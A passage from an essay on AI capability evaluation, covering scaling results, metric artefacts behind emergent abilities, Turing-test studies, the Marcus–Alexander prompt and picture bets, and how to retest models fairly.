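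Arithmetic gives a sharper picture. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. In the 2020 paper that introduced it, Tom Brown and colleagues gave each model fifty solved sums followed by a new one. The percentages of right answers were about as follows:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 9 | 1 |
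| 6.7 billion | 12 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 56 | 8 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80 |

Copying is unlikely to explain the largest model's success at addition. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found fewer than 1 per cent of them. Someone who had seen only the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters might have concluded that this design cannot add, and would have been wrong for the reason Turing gave.

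The smallest GPT-3 model got almost every three-digit addition problem wrong, although it had enough storage for a table of all the answers. The table would have a million entries of 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in total, while the model could store about 250 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

Sums made up a tiny part of GPT-3's training text and competed with everything else for its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this kind of competition by mixing each part of useful biography with seven parts of junk. When training presented each useful fact 100 times, the network stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. A larger model may have had room left over for something as rare as arithmetic. If so, a model trained only on sums should need far fewer parameters, and in 2023 Nayoung Lee and colleagues taught three-digit addition almost perfectly to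 a transformer with about 10 million. Writing the answers backwards helped, because the model then produced the units first and had each carry before it needed it.

Size and training could therefore substitute for each other in arithmetic. The GPT-3 results show that the small models' failures were not caused by the transformer architecture, but they don't show that 175 billion parameters were necessary to overcome them. Current models usually avoid the problem by writing out the steps of a long sum or running a calculator program.

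More storage can also hurt. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary text and found that models memorised individual passages until they were about full. The models began to improve on text they had not seen only when there was more data than they could hold. A possible explanation is that a model without room for separate entries has to share information between them, much as the adding book that fits in Levesque's room has to contain a procedure instead of a table of answers. A model with far more capacity than data has room to store the entries separately. This is a reason to enlarge the data along with the model, as developers do.

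### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The jump in two-digit addition between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters looks abrupt. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that appear only in larger models and could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. If they were right, a small model's failures are nearly useless as evidence about a large one.

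Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
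|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on individual symbols can rise steadily with size while its accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols had to be changed to correct each answer, and the curves became smooth. With enough test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92 per cent of the reported cases of emergence involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

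This explains much of the mystery, but the jump in the right column still matters to anyone who needs the correct sum. A bank cannot use an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. Some jumps also remain when the score gives partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which, even with such a score, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, so performance depended on how well a model had learned to predict text. Adding parameters or data can improve that.

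A small model's score of zero on whole answers is weak evidence of a larger model's limits, because a model that gets half the digits right scores the same as one that produces gibberish. Researchers should look at partial credit across several model sizes. If partial credit rises from 50 to 70 to 80 per cent as the models grow, a larger model will probably get some whole answers right. If it stays flat, the failure may persist in larger models, or the tested models may all have failed to reach one of Du's thresholds, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

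Smooth curves are also easier to find after the fact than to predict. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But in its 2023 report on GPT-4, it acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a task where larger models had been getting worse.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

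That task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran in 2022 and 2023 to find tasks on which larger models score lower. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose Ann has a 90 per cent chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of winning 5, and she takes the bet and wins. The right answer is that she decided badly. But in all the solved examples before the question, good bets won and bad bets lost, so judging by the outcome fits them as well as judging by the odds. Small models guessed, while larger ones were good enough to pick up a pattern from the examples and wrongly learned to judge by the outcome.

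The storage argument implies that extra capacity is at worst useless, so it cannot explain such a result. However, Wei and colleagues later tested the contest's eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout. GPT-4 later got the question about bets right every time. A researcher who saw scores fall across a hundredfold range of sizes and assumed the trend would continue would therefore have been wrong about most of these tasks.

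Other limits came from the training method, which is part of a model's design, and more capacity did not remove them. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, and the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. A model trained to continue human text learns to repeat what people write, including misconceptions such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and more capacity makes it better at this. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on these questions after its training on text, it did only slightly better than its predecessor. Most of the gain came from further training on people's ratings of its answers.

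### Competition mathematics

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters solved 6.9 per cent after training on mathematics. GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters, solved 5.2 per cent when given a few examples. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the existing trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 per cent. That is more than 10^23 times the size of GPT-3, so they judged scaling alone impractical and called for new algorithms.

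Models passed 40 per cent the next year. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google took PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematics in them. They called the result Minerva, and had it write out its reasoning. Because they did this at three sizes, their results separate the effect of size from that of training:

| Parameters | PaLM, score on MATH | Minerva, score on MATH |
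|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% |

Increasing model size improved scores a good deal, but training helped more. The smallest Minerva beat a PaLM model almost seventy times its size. The largest Minerva reached 50 per cent when the researchers let it try each problem many times and took its most common answer. This method adds computation but no parameters.

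Hendrycks and colleagues had claimed only that size *alone* would not be enough, and the PaLM column supports that claim. Anyone who took it as a limit on all future language models was proved wrong within sixteen months. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored about 95 per cent.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the GPT-2 that had solved 6.9 per cent, and it solved 84 per cent of a 500-problem sample from MATH. The problems had been on the internet for years, which may have raised the score, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. DeepSeek trained the small model on solutions written by a model with 671 billion parameters, so the result shows that a small network can have the skill, but leaves open whether anyone could have produced it without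 a large one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found the same shift across the field, with gains coming increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training. These include letting a model spend more computation on intermediate steps, which has helped most with complex problems in mathematics, software and science. They add that more computation in initial training still improves models.

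### Small models that overtook GPT-3

If better training can replace size, models of a fixed size should keep improving. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how fast. They fitted curves to a family of reference models to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to reach a given score. They divided the estimate for a new model's score by that model's actual number of parameters, and called the ratio its capability density. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Among openly released models from 2023 onwards, the best density doubled roughly every three and a half months, a trend they called the densing law.

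At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year. This may be a fair description of two years of benchmarks, though developers also got better at preparing models for benchmarks in that time. But the trend cannot continue for long. After five years, a model would need only about 1.2 million parameters to match the scores of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That many parameters could store some 2.4 million bits, which is less than the plain text of a paperback novel.

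Still, the model size needed for a given score has fallen sharply. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered 44 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, physics and history, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, whose smallest version scored about 53 per cent. That version has 0.6 billion parameters, so GPT-3 is nearly three hundred times as large, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, it stores about 1.2 × 10^9 bits, which is close to the capacity Turing asked for. However, 53 per cent is a poor mark, and the exam questions, like those in MATH, had been public for years.

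After this, Turing's guess at the required storage seems much more plausible than it did in 2019, but his claim that machines lack versatility only because they lack storage seems less plausible. GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model have the same number of parameters, and so about the same storage by any of the measures above, yet the DeepSeek model can do many things that GPT-2 cannot.

### Whether a billion bits can hold a conversation

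Turing's estimate of a billion bits of storage was for conversation, not exams. The best evidence on conversation comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated in 2025. In its version of Turing's game, an interrogator questioned a human and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then had to choose which was the human. The players, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, completed 1,023 games.

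A machine that nobody can tell from a person should win half the time. The machines won as follows:

| Machine | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a short script of rules, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. When they tripled the time to fifteen minutes, Llama 3.1 again won 56 per cent of its games. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent, while ELIZA's share fell to 17 per cent.

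OpenAI has not published the size of its models, but Meta reports that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. If each parameter stores 2 bits, the model can hold about 8 × 10^11 bits, or 810 times what Turing thought necessary. If each stores 3.6 bits, it can hold about 1.5 × 10^12 bits, or about 1,460 times what he thought necessary. Both capacities are within the range he gave for the brain, though well above the lower end.

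This comparison shows that 405 billion parameters are enough to pass this test, but a smaller model might pass too. The results suggest that size had little to do with passing. Instructions that would fit on a few pages raised the same Llama model's score from 38 to 56 per cent, and GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA.

The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human for *not* knowing something, so a machine with a large store of facts has to hide it to win. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such passes show only that developers can optimise a system for a very simple version of the test. The objection is a good one with regard to storage, because five minutes of small talk with a stranger may need much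 less storage than a conversation about anything.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing's figure of 70 per cent was a forecast for about the year 2000, not his criterion for passing. The forecast requires a machine to win only 30 per cent of games. Llama and GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without a persona. ELIZA came within three points of it among the people recruited online, though it consists of a few pages of rules and Turing's forecast assumed a billion bits of storage. ELIZA's result is better evidence about the interrogators than about ELIZA.

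Later tests have used smaller models, or models of unknown size, and none settles the matter. For *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 people compared real online discussions with generated ones. They picked out the real discussion 66 per cent of the time when GPT-4o wrote the other one, but only 56 per cent when Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, wrote it. Llama 3 stores about 140 times Turing's figure. However, the judges could not ask questions, which makes the imitation easier. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to give the machine away, but in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, even judges who were right 60 per cent of the time would usually have seemed to be guessing.

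A proper test of Turing's number would put a model with about 500 million parameters through the procedure that Jones and Bergen used, which would be inexpensive. If the densing law applied to conversation, a model of that size would match Llama 3.1 by about May 2027, 9.7 doublings after Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. But Xiao and colleagues measured benchmark scores, so there is no strong reason to think the law applies to conversation.

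### What still depends on storage

The small models that outscored GPT-3 on exams did not outscore it on every test. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions that a model must answer from memory, without multiple-choice options. GPT-3 got about 71 per cent right in 2020. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, got about 40 per cent with 1 billion parameters, 66 with 4 billion, 78 with 12 billion and 86 with 27 billion. (Google showed Gemma fewer examples before the questions, so the comparison with GPT-3 is rough.) After five years of better training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve competition problems that GPT-3 could not, but a model of that size still recalls fewer facts than GPT-3 did.

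A model needs to store a method for solving equations only once, but each isolated fact, such as the name of an actor who played a minor part in a 1962 film, takes up additional bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's ceiling applies to facts of this kind, and no amount of training took their networks much above it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this to estimate the size of models whose developers keep the number of parameters secret, based on the facts the models can recall.

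GPT-3 stored far less than its capacity of about 350 billion bits of facts, because its training text was short for a model of its size and most facts would have appeared only a few times. This is probably why a model with 12 billion parameters could outperform it. So even for facts, a larger future model may store less than a smaller one that trained for longer, until the smaller one reaches its capacity.

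Turing's argument therefore holds best for limits on memory. A small machine cannot store much, and a larger one of the same design can store proportionally more. Size often improved skills too, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic, but in most of the cases above somebody later got the same skill into a much smaller model. The earlier small models had failed because they lacked the right contents. Turing partly expected this, since he thought filling a machine's memory would be harder than building it, but he could not have known how inefficiently early models would use their capacity.

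A model can also look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters. For a game in which a machine impersonates one particular person, Wellyanto and colleagues gave a language model ten years of one author's private messages to search, without training it on them. Friends and colleagues who talked to both the author and the machine correctly told them apart in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few rounds to distinguish the result from guessing. Looking facts up can greatly reduce the number of parameters a model needs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. The database fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a model with a thousandth as many parameters can look facts up there.

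## Whether passing an old test shows that a limit has gone

A new model's correct answer to a question that an older one got wrong does not show that the limit behind the error has gone, though people tend to conclude that it does. The question may have been in the new model's training data, or the new model may now fail at something the old one could do. The dispute between Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander began over fifteen prompts (texts given to a model to continue or answer), and much of it was about how each side had chosen them.

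### Marcus's lists and Alexander's retests

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to complete. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and also gave the right languages for Rome and Shanghai. It got only one of five less prominent places right, and gave Creole for Mykonos. It also gave five as the total of two trophies plus another, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. Marcus thought OpenAI had given the idea of learning everything from text every possible advantage, so he took the failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches.

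In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander tested a recent version of GPT-3 on nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked. He then tried six prompts that Marcus and Ernest Davis had published as failures of the original GPT-3, and gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6. The half mark was for a prompt about a lawyer whose only clean outfit is a bathing suit. The model recognised that people don't normally wear one in court, but then suggested how the lawyer might justify it. Alexander concluded that each failure on Marcus's lists disappeared within a year or two, in the next model. He expected the same to happen with pictures, given a successor to DALL-E 2 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". He did not claim to have shown that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

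These results are decent evidence that newer models made fewer of these errors, but weaker evidence that size was the reason. GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but OpenAI had also trained the version Alexander used on answers that people had written or rated highly. As far as outsiders know, this training was the main difference between the two versions of GPT-3 in his second comparison. Such training can matter more than size, since people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations and ratings, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

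Marcus replied that the same general kinds of failure kept recurring. He also pointed out that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have added the published examples to it. Others had similar suspicions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once answered with a ramble about krill and North Korean phone users, but when tested again later, it gave the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had tried to rule out such patching by pairing each of Marcus's prompts with a similar one, and he found no sign of it.

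### Retesting only the failures

Davis noticed a different problem, which would remain even if nobody had patched anything. Alexander had retested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not backsliding. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, but not the same 50:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 30 | 20 |
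| Old model wrong | 20 | 30 |

Someone who retests only the old model's 50 failures will find that the new model gets 20 of them right, and may report that it has fixed 40 per cent of the errors. Retesting only the 50 successes would make the new model look worse, because it gets 20 of those wrong. The two models are equally good. The table could even show two runs of a single model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

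Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore ran their whole list again, successes included, on a GPT-3 version from 2022:

| | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

This looks like far less progress than Alexander found. With only 80 prompts, chance alone would often produce a difference of five points. Davis and Marcus also found some backsliding. If two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven. GPT-3 gave that answer in 2020 but answered five in 2022. But they ran each prompt only once in 2022. A model that answers the frog question correctly seven times in ten will go from a right answer to a wrong one in 21 per cent of pairs of runs (0.7 × 0.3), so one such change is weak evidence that the model got worse.

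The list also had a selection problem. Marcus and Davis (2020) explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that they first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably without keeping a record of them. They call their totals of successes and failures "essentially meaningless". This selection makes the original GPT-3 look worse than it was. It also leaves fewer prompts that GPT-3 passed and a later model might fail, so Davis's objection to Alexander applies, in a milder form, to the list that he and Marcus reran.

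The score also depends heavily on who marks the answers. Davis and Marcus's rerun included the six prompts that Alexander had used. Alexander scored GPT-3 at 4.5 out of 6, while Davis and Marcus counted three successes, two failures and one flawed answer. The answers differed a little, and so did the marking. For the bathing suit, Davis and Marcus got much the same reply as Alexander but counted it as a failure, partly because theirs added that a court might allow the outfit in hot weather. Asked what to do when a restaurant forgets the spoon for a bowl of soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, or for a fork if there were none, and they counted this as a failure because of the fork. Under marking this strict, a model can become much more sensible without its score changing much. Davis and Marcus did report that the 2022 version gave far fewer bizarre answers.

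### The picture bet

Alexander also made a bet about pictures, on terms that avoided some of these problems. He had found DALL-E 2 bad at compositionality, or combining the parts of a description correctly. Asked for a fox wearing lipstick and an astronaut, it might draw all three but put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought that fixing this would take a real model of the world, and in June 2022 they bet 100 dollars on it.

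Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, repeats the terms. There were five prompts, each specifying an artistic style:

- a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth (stained glass)
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting)
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail (digital art)
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick (3D render)
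- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball (pixel art)

On 1 June 2025, the best model available would draw ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt counted as passed if at least one picture was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes.

The test is much easier if only the best of ten pictures counts. If a model draws any given prompt correctly one time in ten, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is about 77 per cent. So a model that got nine pictures in ten wrong would probably have won the bet. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave DALL-E 2 fourteen difficult prompts of their own, with ten pictures for each. It passed five prompts, or 36 per cent, if one fully correct picture was enough, and none if all ten had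 to be correct.

The prompts stayed the same for three years while the models changed:

| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen | 0 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
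| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |

Alexander declared victory in September 2022 in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had changed the people in his prompts to robots because Imagen refused to draw people. Many readers disagreed with his marking, and Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings for AI developers, had ten people check the pictures. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over the best llama because some did not think the round object at its rear was a bell. Nobody thought any robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked twenty people to compare pictures from DALL-E 2 and Imagen without telling them which model had drawn which. They preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts, although Alexander had given it a score of zero and Imagen a score of three. Alexander withdrew his claim.

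*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) gives the number of correct pictures for each prompt. DALL-E 3 got nine of ten cats right, but only two of ten farmers and none of the thirty pictures for the other three prompts. Its score of two out of five therefore counted the farmer, which it drew correctly only occasionally, the same as the cat, which it drew reliably. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* found Imagen 3's pictures fairly convincing. Alexander would have given it the three passes he needed to win, but he could not reach Chen for an official verdict. GPT-4o then passed all five prompts on the first try, and the referee named in the bet's terms agreed that Alexander had won.

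The win settles the bet but does not show whether size made the difference. Alexander had expected a bigger DALL-E of basically the same kind to solve these problems, but DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. DALL-E 2 and 3 are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, whereas GPT-4o makes pictures within the same network that handles language, one piece after another, much as it writes text. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the new design from that of any increase in size.

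### Old prompts and new ones

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that this showed AI had mastered compositionality in pictures, as Alexander claimed. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained on them or on many pictures made to resemble them. That would help the model with those prompts without giving it a general ability. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data.

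*Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (Marcus, 2022) draws a comparison with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums in Berlin in 1904. When asked for 12 plus 13, Hans tapped his hoof 25 times. He was actually watching the questioner, and stopped when he sensed a change in their posture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this by having people ask questions whose answers they did not know. More sums from people who knew the answers would never have revealed the trick, because it worked on all of them.

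Marcus therefore tried new prompts on GPT-4o. One asked for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. GPT-4o got this prompt wrong four times in a row, for instance by giving the bear two heads. Marcus argued that the model did well on prompts people had already discussed and worse on others, which is what contamination would produce.

But his prompt was also much harder than those in the bet, since it had more figures and most of them had the wrong number of parts. Two other examples help separate newness from difficulty. Marcus reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that was new but no more complicated than those in the bet. Alexander reported a failure on a longer prompt made largely of familiar parts, for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a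 newspaper with a particular headline, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

| | Few details | Many or odd details |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar material | Right (the five prompts) | Wrong (the fox with the newspaper) |
| New material | Right (the scientist) | Wrong (the figures on a stage) |

In these examples, GPT-4o's success depended on how much the prompt asked for, not on whether the material was new. This counts against contamination as the main explanation, though the table has too few prompts, all picked by the two disputants, to rule it out. It also suggests that the limit had moved to longer descriptions rather than disappeared. Alexander compared the failure to that of a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the model can access the prompt throughout.

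Larger studies also find that newer models still struggle with longer descriptions. In December 2025, Amita Kamath and colleagues re-examined GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023 that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions. They found that the best models had mastered its short prompts, and that its automatic marking had drifted from human judgement by as much as 17.7 percentage points. They wrote a successor that combines more elements in each prompt, and current models did considerably worse on it.

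Marcus ended his reply by forecasting that counterexamples to compositionality would still be "easy to find at the end of 2027". He had found half a dozen failures of GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he blamed limitations inherent in language models. But he gave no failure rate, so, as with the bet he offered on GPT-4, he could be right even if failures had become rare. Counting failures on a fixed number of prompts, generated at random by a method both sides had agreed on, would test the forecast better.

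### When a failure overstates a limit

Failing a test can be as misleading as passing one. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she actually says when she may be tired or distracted. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may have an ability but fail a test of it because of some unrelated feature of the test.

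Alexander thought this had happened with some of Marcus's prompts. One described someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and left the model to fill in which language they speak fluently. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both completed it with Spanish, which Marcus counted as an error. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely boast of speaking fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess. When he started a sentence about the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 completed it with English.

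Marcus and Davis (2020) anticipated this defence in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. GPT-3 had continued a story about a person who drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it by saying that the person died. When they rewrote the story as a question with two possible answers, dangerous or safe, GPT-3 correctly chose safe. They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, which is a good objection for anyone who relies on a model's answers. The correct answer was also weak evidence of competence, because a random guess would be right half the time.

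A failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing, either. Alexander put the questions to a five-year-old girl, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. He asked whether anyone would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world. Few people would, though one child is a very small sample. He also turned down Marcus's bet on GPT-4, because he agreed that Marcus would find plenty of failures. They disagreed about whether the failures would keep getting rarer until models reasoned as well as people.

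Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases in which researchers made the best systems look less capable than they were. Many involve old results. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test, which fooled the systems of the time but not people. Researchers went on citing this as a fact about neural networks in general, although later models did much better:

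| Model | Ordinary passages | Passages with a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 |
| BERT (2018) | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet (2019) | 89 | 69 |

The scores are out of 100 and give partial credit. On the misleading passages, they rose from 39 to 69 in two years. XLNet still did far worse on these than on ordinary passages, so the weakness remained, but someone who cited the 2017 figure in 2021 was describing systems that hardly anyone still used.

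Bowman also looked at a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. He illustrated the effect of this delay with a Winograd test, a kind of test that Hector Levesque proposed. It asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". BERT did slightly worse than chance on one such test, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a very similar architecture, scored 96 per cent. A paper that tested only BERT would have reported a limit that DeBERTa, which was better trained, did not have. Developers now release models much more often than they did in 2021, so a study that takes a year to publish is likely to describe models that its readers have stopped using.

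Test sets built from a model's own errors mislead in a different way. Researchers sometimes pay people to write questions until a particular model gets one wrong, and keep only the questions it failed. That model then scores zero on the set, however rarely it makes mistakes, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman pointed out that one could do the same to a careful person by collecting the questions on which her judgement differs from the majority's. She would score zero too, although many of the questions would be matters of opinion. Such sets can still help to find weaknesses, but the score cannot show how common those weaknesses are.

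Marcus and Davis's list was partly selected for failures, because they had dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon answered well. Such a list can make the old model look worse than it is. A different model can then seem to be a big improvement, even if it is no better overall and only makes different mistakes. Davis made a similar selection in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), where he called the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned leaving out about ten correct answers about one story.

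### A puzzle with a thousand moves

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, shows how hard it can be to tell a limit of a model from a limit of a test. They gave puzzles to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10.

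The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they could have written more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues thought this showed a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who named the language model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but it raised some serious objections. One was that the models had to list every move in at most 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, that allows 6,400 moves, enough for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). No model could have given a full answer for 13 or more discs, however well it understood the puzzle. However, the models were already failing at around eight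 to ten discs, so the length limit explains only part of the result.

Another objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues were wrong to count the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

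Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and several wrote one correctly. This shows that they could produce the method, but not that they had worked it out themselves. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so their training data must have contained many such programs.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests a month later. When they used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models could handle more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at about eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. So the apparent limit on river crossings came largely from the test, while the limit on the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real.

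A small error rate could produce such a collapse without any sudden loss of ability, as with exact-match scores in arithmetic. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, independently, has a 28 per cent chance of getting all 127 moves right with 7 discs, and about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting every move right with 10.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake by making errors at each move very rare. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call gave the model the current position and the general method and asked for just one move, and the system chose each move by a vote among several answers. The model was evidently capable of every step, but the researchers supplied the method, divided up the work and organised the voting,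 so their result does not show that the model could have managed the whole task by itself. Shojaee and colleagues had found a real limit on what certain models could do in one long answer, but this did not show that language models could not be part of a system that solves the same puzzle at a much larger size.

### What a fair retest needs

Suppose someone wants to know whether picture models have overcome the trouble with foxes and lipstick. Running the five old prompts again would tell her little, since every developer could have seen them. She could instead proceed as follows:

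1. Write a recipe, such as "a watercolour of a *nurse* in a *bakery* holding an *otter* wearing a *bow tie*", and have a program fill the gaps at random from long lists. This gives fresh prompts that are about as hard as the old ones.
2. Keep all the prompts the program produces, including those that the old model gets right, so that backsliding can show up.
3. Run the old model and the newest one on every prompt, several times each, and report how often each succeeds as well as whether it ever does.
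4. Try a few wordings, chosen before seeing any results, and give each model as much room to work as the task requires.
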